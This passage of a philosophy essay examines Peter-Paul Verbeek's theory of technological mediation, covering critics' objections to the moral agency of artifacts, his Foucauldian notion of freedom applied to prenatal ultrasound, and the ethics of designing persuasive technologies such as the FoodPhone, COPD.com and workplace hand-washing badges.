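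They also object that Verbeek considers only intentions and freedom, although moral agency requires the ability to reason about what is right. Verbeek concedes in a footnote that moral reasoning is part of a proper definition and says he could likewise treat it as a result of interaction between people and things. That argument would have the same gap, because when a person works through a dilemma with pen and paper, the paper does none of the reasoning, even if it helps the person reason better.

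A medical case in the 2014 chapter is harder for the critics to answer. Doctors implanted an electrode in the brain of a man with Parkinson's disease. The stimulation greatly relieved his symptoms, but he began extramarital relationships, spent too much money and was not really aware of the change until the device was off. Without the stimulation, he was bedridden. While the device was off, he finally chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could turn it on and the staff could protect him from himself. Verbeek sees the man's intentions under stimulation as the product of an entity that was half human and half technology.

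No gun changes its owner's desires so directly. A drug or a brain tumour can, but people then ask how responsible the patient was, not whether the tumour was partly to blame. Illies and Meijers allow for this. They say an artifact can reduce someone's responsibility without taking on any of it, as when a driver did not know how fast a new car would accelerate.

### Accounts that do without shared agency

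Peterson and Spahn hold that ordinary moral theory can already account for whatever is true in Verbeek's account. According to their Weak Neutrality Thesis, artifacts are never moral agents and never responsible, but can affect how an action should be judged. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, millions die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The intention is the same in both cases, but anyone who gives some weight to consequences will judge the two acts differently because of the bomb.

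The thesis requires only people, actions and consequences, and it can also account for mountains, since an avalanche can affect how we judge an action in the same way. But we can learn little about ultrasound from the bomb example, because the scan changes the options parents choose between, while the bomb changes what happens after the terrorist has chosen.

Illies and Meijers use the term "action scheme" for the set of actions open to a person in a given situation, each more or less attractive. Their example is a doctor driving to her night shift after a row with her husband. A speed bump leaves her free to drive fast but makes it less attractive, because she might damage the car. If the car is her husband's pride and she is angry enough, the bump may instead make speeding more attractive. Designers therefore have what Illies and Meijers call a second-order responsibility for how their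 work changes other people's options.

Peterson and Spahn had criticized an earlier version of this view. They imagine that engineers invent a source of safe, clean energy that certainly nobody will ever use. Peterson and Spahn find it implausible that the invention improved the situation, as Illies and Meijers would have to say. They also argue that only actions, not sets of options, can be morally better or worse. Illies and Meijers reply that the driver of a runaway trolley is in a morally worse situation if the only two options both kill people than if there is a third option that kills nobody.

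Illies and Meijers have the stronger argument here. An option that nobody takes may be worthless, but designers seldom know in advance that nobody will take it, and some users will take the options they are given. Peterson and Spahn also argue that giving people new options is itself an action, so "second-order" responsibility is ordinary responsibility. Even if they are right, designers are just as responsible for what they make possible.

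Brey asks what a wider concept of agency would reveal and what it would hide. He agrees that philosophers have neglected the moral influence of artifacts. But we can argue with, persuade or threaten a person, while we can only build, alter or remove a speed bump, and a concept that covers both makes this difference harder to see. He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. If safe driving is the aim, a speed bump is an intentional factor and a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one.

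To judge how well a camera system protects privacy, for example, Brey would examine the software, the operators, the rules they follow and the room where they view the images. He would then hold only people responsible. It is not absurd to call mountains and trees moral factors, because the term does not imply agency. But almost anything can be a factor, so the term does not help to decide which factors matter most. Brey also counts Verbeek among those who regard artifacts as moral agents, which Verbeek denies. Brey's worry about losing sight of human deliberation still applies to the claim that humans have no moral agency of their own.

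In a 2006 article that Van de Poel quotes, Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, argues that one can deny that computer systems are moral agents without denying that they have moral importance. Van de Poel adds the example of laws, which people make and which shape what people do. One can take laws seriously and call them just or unjust without regarding them as moral agents. The comparison undermines Verbeek's suggestion that ethics can account properly for technology only by redefining agency.

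### Knives, self-driving cars and autopilots

Arzroomchilar and Novotný also object that Verbeek's theory does not distinguish a knife from a self-driving car. In his theory, both shape what people do, and neither is an agent by itself. The two critics would place the car closer to human beings than the knife is, because it has to "decide" how to react in traffic situations that nobody foresaw. They also allow that a robot may one day be a full moral agent.

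In 2014 Verbeek separates technologies that mediate intentions from those that induce them, such as a "persuasive mirror" that shows people how they will look later in life if they keep their present habits, and from implants that merge with the body. These distinctions are relevant, but they sort technologies by their relation to a person. They do not cover what a car can detect or how it selects a response, which is what one wants to know if it brakes for a pedestrian while its passenger is asleep.

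However, operating alone is not the same as being morally autonomous. In the same 2014 volume, Johnson and Merel Noorman point out that an automatic pilot flies the plane only because people designed it, connected it to the other systems and decided when it should take over. They compare it with a literary agent, who acts for an author, uses her own judgment and has to explain her decisions afterwards. People give human agents responsibility as well as tasks, but they give artifacts only tasks, so the owner of a clock that runs backwards calls it broken rather than irresponsible.

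Johnson and Noorman doubt that greater independence alone would change this, and they think it is a mistake to suggest that machines might have moral autonomy. Brey is slightly more open. He thinks some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation but will probably still lack other features of human agents. Both positions depend on what the machine can do by itself. Verbeek sets that question aside when he locates agency in combinations of people and things.

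### What depends on the word "agency"

Van de Poel says he largely agrees with Verbeek about how people should design and use technology. The two could give engineers much the same advice, which raises the question of what they disagree about.

Johnson and Noorman distinguish three meanings of "agency": making a causal difference, performing a task on someone's behalf, and acting autonomously in the way that makes a person morally responsible. Artifacts make a causal difference, which none of Verbeek's critics denies. A traffic light also performs a task that a police officer might otherwise perform, though Johnson and Noorman regard talk of its "acting for" the authorities as a metaphor. Verbeek himself says that artifacts cannot be responsible. Johnson and Noorman read his claim that things "contribute" to moral actions as very close to a claim about causes, and his replies to Peterson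 and van de Poel support this reading.

Verbeek has a practical reason for wanting a stronger word. In *Morality in Design*, he complains that engineering ethics concentrates on designers' decisions and responsibilities and remains too external to the technologies themselves. Similarly, Powers and Johnson called artifacts agents in 2004 to draw attention to the moral consequences of design. Two years later, Johnson denied that computers are moral agents but still insisted on their moral importance, so it is possible to draw attention to these consequences without calling artifacts agents.

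The claim that humans lack moral agency, by contrast, cannot be settled by choosing another word for what artifacts do. Verbeek wants people to examine how technologies affect them, redesign those that do harm, and take responsibility for the results. In his account, only humans can do any of this, and that ability is what his critics mean by moral agency.

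## Freedom as a relation to technology, and who can shape it

A scan can leave parents with a decision about a pregnancy, and a wide road can tempt a driver to speed, so it is not obvious in what sense these people choose freely. In *Moralizing Technology*, Verbeek distinguishes freedom, the ability to take a stance toward outside influences, from autonomy, the absence of such influences. He thinks nobody has autonomy. In the symposium that Selinger introduced, Verbeek says that taking a stance involves understanding how a technology affects one's life and becoming actively involved in that effect.

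Verbeek takes the idea from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian. Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) described how prisons, schools and factories train people until they supervise themselves. His best-known example was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a circular prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In the last two volumes of his *History of Sexuality* (1984), Foucault asked how people who live under such influences can also form themselves. He found that the ancient Greeks and Romans dealt with sexual passion less by forbidding particular acts than by practising a way of living with it without being ruled by it. Foucault thought all ethics involves forming oneself in this way, because whoever adopts a moral code also becomes a certain kind of person.

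### Foucault's four aspects of self-constitution

Foucault divided self-constitution into four aspects, and in his 2008 article on ultrasound Verbeek adapted each of them to technology.

The ethical substance is the part of themselves that people work on. For Kant it was people's intentions, and for the Greeks it was their passions. For Verbeek it is the kind of person someone becomes by using technologies and dealing with their influence. For expectant parents, this includes whether they see themselves as having to judge if their child should be born.

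The mode of subjection is the way people come to recognize a moral demand as binding, for example through scripture, the order of nature or reason. Verbeek adds technological mediation, because the existence of a scan can make preventing a disease look like the parents' responsibility. This is the least convincing of his adaptations. Believers treat scripture as an authority on what they should do, whereas a scan only raises the question of what to do. If parents conclude that they ought to prevent the birth, their reason comes from their doctors, their society or their own convictions.

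Self practices are the activities through which people shape themselves. Foucault called them ascetic, by which he meant gaining some distance from one's situation, not necessarily giving anything up. Verbeek therefore rejects Heidegger's advice to use technology only when it is unavoidable. He wants people to use it deliberately, anticipating how it will affect them and adjusting their use.

Teleology concerns what people hope to become. Foucault's examples were becoming pure, immortal, free, or master of oneself. Verbeek asks "what kind of mediated subjects do we want to be?" Kamphof, who writes about care, asks instead what relationships with others we want. *Towards a Phenomenology of Technologically Mediated Moral Change* suggests the difference may be one of focus, since carers who protect other people's privacy are also choosing what sort of people to be. Kamphof's question fits prenatal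 screening rather well, because the parents' decision also affects the child and any siblings.

### What parents can do with screening

Verbeek describes four ways for parents to deal with screening. One is to use the scan only to date the pregnancy. The parents can then go on expecting a child without having to judge its health, but they depend on the sonographer to keep any other findings to herself.

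Expectant parents can also learn the risk of a disorder but refuse amniocentesis. They use the result to prepare for a child who may be ill, and accept uncertainty because they do not want to risk a miscarriage. Today the nearest equivalent is to take the blood test and decline any invasive follow-up.

Other parents take every test because they have decided they want to know and are willing to act on the results. They may fear, for example, how a serious disease would affect their other children. They accept the decision as theirs and judge it by its consequences. In Verbeek's view, a couple who take the same tests only because the clinic offers them have not made this choice.

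Finally, parents can refuse scans altogether, and those who refuse for different reasons become different moral subjects. Some believe that nobody may end an unborn life, and so they live by a norm they held before the pregnancy. Others do not want to be put in the position of deciding.

Foucault's scheme doesn't determine which of these parents should choose. Verbeek says they can still draw on virtue ethics, Kantian duties or a utilitarian weighing of consequences. He also says they have to accept the pregnancy and the availability of screening as given, so their freedom lies in how they respond to them.

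Being able to respond to a technology is not much freedom, since even a prisoner can take a stance toward his cell. Verbeek's requirement that people become involved in a technology's effects is therefore important, because it makes their degree of freedom depend on how much they can change. By this standard, parents who can refuse a test have considerable freedom, and the prisoner has very little.

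### Peterson's charge of Newspeak

Peterson objects that this is not what "freedom" means. He compares Verbeek's vocabulary to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Philosophers who make freedom a condition of moral agency mean freedom in the ordinary sense, so Peterson thinks it is uninteresting that people and artifacts together can meet Verbeek's redefined condition.

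Verbeek replies that he builds on older conceptions of freedom, Isaiah Berlin's and Foucault's, and that developing new concepts has always been philosophers' job. Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master. Verbeek's freedom is closer to positive liberty. This makes Berlin an awkward source for him, because Berlin feared that rulers would use that idea to justify coercing people in the name of their "true" selves. Designers who try to make people live more healthily raise a milder form of the same worry.

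Peterson's charge is weak as a point about language. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them, which is close to what Verbeek calls freedom. But if autonomy can mean this, Verbeek has less reason to give it up. The view of autonomy he rejects does appear in recent work. *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users' Digital Well-Being*, a 2025 review of 240 papers, attributes to a leading psychological theory the view that autonomy is freedom from external control or influence. But many defenders of autonomy never claimed that anyone escapes all influence.

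Van de Poel rejects Verbeek's account of moral agency but accepts his account of freedom. He thinks it shows convincingly that people can be moral agents in a world full of technology. He also notes that Verbeek admits technologies are not free in this sense. Only a person can take a stance toward an influence, so this definition of freedom supports human agency better than it supports the distributed agency Verbeek wanted it for.

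### Designing influences on purpose

If people are free to the extent that they can understand and alter a technology's effects, designers help determine how free they are. Verbeek tests this idea on persuasive technology and on ambient intelligence, in which surroundings respond to people. Both influence people more subtly than a speed bump does. Brey (2006) reports that Philips, Nokia and Siemens backed ambient intelligence.

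*Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology* (Verbeek 2009) discusses the FoodPhone, which was meant to help obese people lose weight. Users photograph everything they eat, send in the pictures and receive a calorie count. Verbeek warns that this could worsen an eating disorder by making users think about food even more, and could make meals with friends awkward. Similarly, a meter that shows fuel consumption may lead drivers to feel environmentally responsible when they could have taken the train.

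Such influences differ in how strong they are and how easily people notice them. The design researcher Nynke Tromp uses these two differences to distinguish four types:

| | Easy to notice | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a building of several storeys with no lift |
| Weak | Persuasive: a beep that reminds drivers to wear a seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine placed where colleagues will meet and talk |

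Verbeek thinks that even coercive technology can leave room for freedom. In a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, a system located each car and kept it within the local speed limit. Verbeek reports that most users came to like it and drove more calmly. He concludes that they gave up some supposed autonomy and gained a form of freedom in return. But people can grow fond of restrictions they had no say in, so their satisfaction does not show that they were free. His better argument is that technology was influencing the drivers before the trial too, because fast cars and wide roads had encouraged them to speed.

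### A method applied to a lung-disease system

In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) sets out a method in which designers anticipate a product's effects, assess them and build in the ones they want. His example is COPD.com, a system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which severely reduces lung capacity. These patients need enough exercise to slow the disease but must not overtax themselves. Sensors on the body record their activity and physical condition, and a website advises them how much to exercise.

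Designers try to anticipate the effects by asking whether the system acts on patients physically, through information or through their surroundings. They also ask which of Tromp's four types of influence it has, and whether it changes individual lives or wider social practices. Verbeek expects that constant monitoring could lead patients to see their whole lives in medical terms. Patients would have more control over their treatment but also more responsibility when something went wrong. Nurses might spend less time talking with patients and more time making the system work.

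For the assessment, Verbeek extends a model that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in 1999 for judging persuasive technology by its designers' intentions, its methods and its outcomes. He adds the effects that designers did not intend but could have foreseen. The designers of COPD.com would therefore have to give arguments for and against:

1. steering patients' exercise, which is the intended effect;
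2. side effects such as medicalizing their lives;
3. influencing them through advice, as opposed to some stronger or less visible means;
4. the daily lives and relations with nurses that would result.

Verbeek suggests that the designers could then change the product to prevent patients from checking their condition more than twice a day, and that the rules for using the system could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor. The staff could also help patients decide when to ignore the advice.

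The method turns a general worry about medicalization into specific proposals, but it does not settle whether they are good. A limit of two checks might keep one patient from becoming obsessed but prevent another from noticing a dangerous decline. To decide, the designers would need medical evidence and the patients' own views. *Designing a good life* (2012) offers engineers a different aid, a matrix for exploring how a technology might change people's beliefs about what is true, what they can do and what they should do. The article applies it to the Google PowerMeter.

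Ed van Hinte, a design writer who reviewed Verbeek's book in 2012, regretted that its chapters on design mostly concern simple ways of steering behaviour and largely drop unexpected dilemmas like those raised by ultrasound. The book's method could apply to these dilemmas too. For example, designers of a scanner could show the fetus's real size beside the enlarged image, or have the software measure the neck only if the parents ask.

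### Whether designers can predict use

Ihde doubts that designers can do any of this reliably. Technologies are multistable, designers often don't get the effects they intend, and the situation is so complex that he sees no simple guide for designing good effects into products. He expects people to go on "muddling through". He also suspects Verbeek of coming too close to believing the promises made for ambient intelligence.

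Verbeek's own examples support the main point. He reports that energy-saving light bulbs led to higher energy consumption because they were so cheap to use that people left them on and lit up their gardens. Speed bumps can attract skateboarders, which may not make a road safer.

Verbeek concedes to Ihde that designers cannot predict use exactly, but says they can make an "educated guess" and have a duty to do so. This is a reasonable reply for effects like those of the FoodPhone, which someone familiar with eating disorders could foresee. For effects that nobody could have guessed, designers have to watch what happens after release and be ready to change the product. Van de Poel's work suggests a further condition, the informed consent of users. Selinger explains that Van de Poel regards the introduction of a disruptive technology as a social experiment, possibly one conducted without its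 subjects' informed consent. If Ihde is right about prediction, consent matters more, because users bear the risk of the designers' mistakes.

### Users who cannot change the system

In *The Machine and the Ghost*, her review of the book for The New Republic, Christine Rosen asks who is supposed to do the shaping. She observes that Verbeek slips into the passive voice, writing that "arrangements should be developed" to democratize technology without saying by whom. Her example is HyGenius, a system installed in restaurant and hospital bathrooms that uses sensors in employees' badges to let employers monitor whether they wash their hands properly. Rosen asks how much an employee can "coshape" such a badge.

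She also thinks appeals to designers will fail. Companies want persuasive technology to be unobtrusive, because it works best when people no longer realize they are using it. Companies also have little motive to add safeguards or give users control, and they pay for much of the research. B. J. Fogg, who founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, wrote that the field studies the changes designers intend, not unintended outcomes.

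Later work gives her some support. Fogg's definition of persuasive technology excluded coercion and deception, but *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* describes a newer definition that covers systems acting "in or against the interests of its users". *Behavior change beyond intervention* (2026) explains that Fogg also recognized persuasion that starts with users, as when someone chooses a device to change a habit. He still advised researchers to focus on the intentions of designers and organizations, and they did. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025) describes ambient systems that act before the user does anything, like a car that unlocks as its owner approaches. It is difficult for users to take a stance toward such systems if they never notice the influence.

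Rosen, however, combines two problems, hidden influence and unequal power. Verbeek's call for greater awareness addresses the first. The badge is an example of the second, and understanding it would not make an employee much freer, since someone who knows exactly what it records may still be unable to take it off without losing the job.

Verbeek has partial answers to the problem of power. His 2006 article recommended constructive technology assessment, in which users, pressure groups, designers and companies meet during development and try to agree on a design. He wanted them also to discuss how the product would influence behaviour, which they might otherwise overlook. But a firm that profits from hiding this influence has no reason to call such a meeting, and if the aim is consensus, the firm can block any change it dislikes.

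In *On Art and the Democratization of Things*, Verbeek (2012) argues that influential technology should have democratic support and suggests that governments could make speed limiters compulsory. He also wants artists to expose how things influence people. Some artists have performed in front of security cameras and then used a legal right to demand the recordings. This made the surveillance visible, but it was the legal right that gave the artists some power over the people watching.

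In the same essay, Verbeek criticizes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue in *Nudge* that designers should steer people toward better choices while always leaving them a way to opt out. He objects that nobody can opt out of technological influence, any more than out of gravity. This is true of technology as a whole but not of a particular device. A canteen customer can walk past the salads and take a croquette while remaining subject to other influences, but the employee with the badge has no such choice. An opt-out is therefore a good way to protect freedom as Verbeek defines it.

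Verbeek discusses power most directly in *Resistance is futile* (2013), a reply to Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology in the neo-Marxist tradition who analyses power in terms of oppression and liberation. Verbeek regards power relations as networks in which people become who they are, not as external threats, and he would replace resistance with "critical and creative accompaniment" of technological development. But employees whom a workplace has shaped can still have interests opposed to their employer's. If they refuse the badge together, or bargain over who may see the records, they are taking a stance toward the badge's influence and trying to change it, so Verbeek's definition of freedom gives him no reason to exclude resistance.

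The best reply to Rosen is that employees, regulators and voters can sometimes shape technology together in ways a single user cannot. Verbeek's analysis helps them understand how a technology influences people, which they need to know before deciding what to demand. Rosen is still right that individual self-practices and designers' good intentions are not enough.

### Keeping a technology out

Van der Burg objects that Verbeek gives people little basis for keeping technology out of a part of life. This objection would still apply even if everyone had a say in design.

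In the 2013 chapter on design, Verbeek says that people can still reject a technology and that some relations between people and technologies are more desirable than others. His method also allows designers to abandon a product after assessing it, and he accepts that parents may refuse scans. These remarks answer the charge that he regards every new technology as inevitable, but in them he does not say when people should reject one.

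Verbeek has a reason to be wary of fixed limits. In the 2008 article, he cites the Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries on the history of anaesthesia. Critics first condemned it on moral and theological grounds, but today it would be immoral to operate without it. Banning it by the standards of the time would have been a terrible mistake. The example shows that moral standards can improve along with technology, but not that they always do. Someone deciding about a new technology still needs a way to tell whether a change in standards is an improvement.

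Verbeek's work does suggest one limit. In the 2009 article, he warns that persuasive technology can impose a view of the good life on users without their knowing it. The design of the persuasive mirror, which discourages drinking and late nights, rests on the assumption that a long, healthy life is better than a shorter one with more pleasure. He points out that liberal democracies normally leave this question to individuals, so using a device to settle it for them without their knowledge threatens a basic principle of theirs. His definition of freedom supports the same conclusion, because if freedom is the ability to take a stance toward an influence, people have good reason to keep out technologies that take this ability away.

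This test would rule out some hidden forms of persuasion, but not ultrasound, which parents can see, discuss and refuse. Someone who wants to keep reproduction free of screening needs another argument, such as that screening makes parents' acceptance of their children conditional on test results. Verbeek's theory could help describe such a change, but people would still have to decide whether the change was bad enough to justify doing without the scans.
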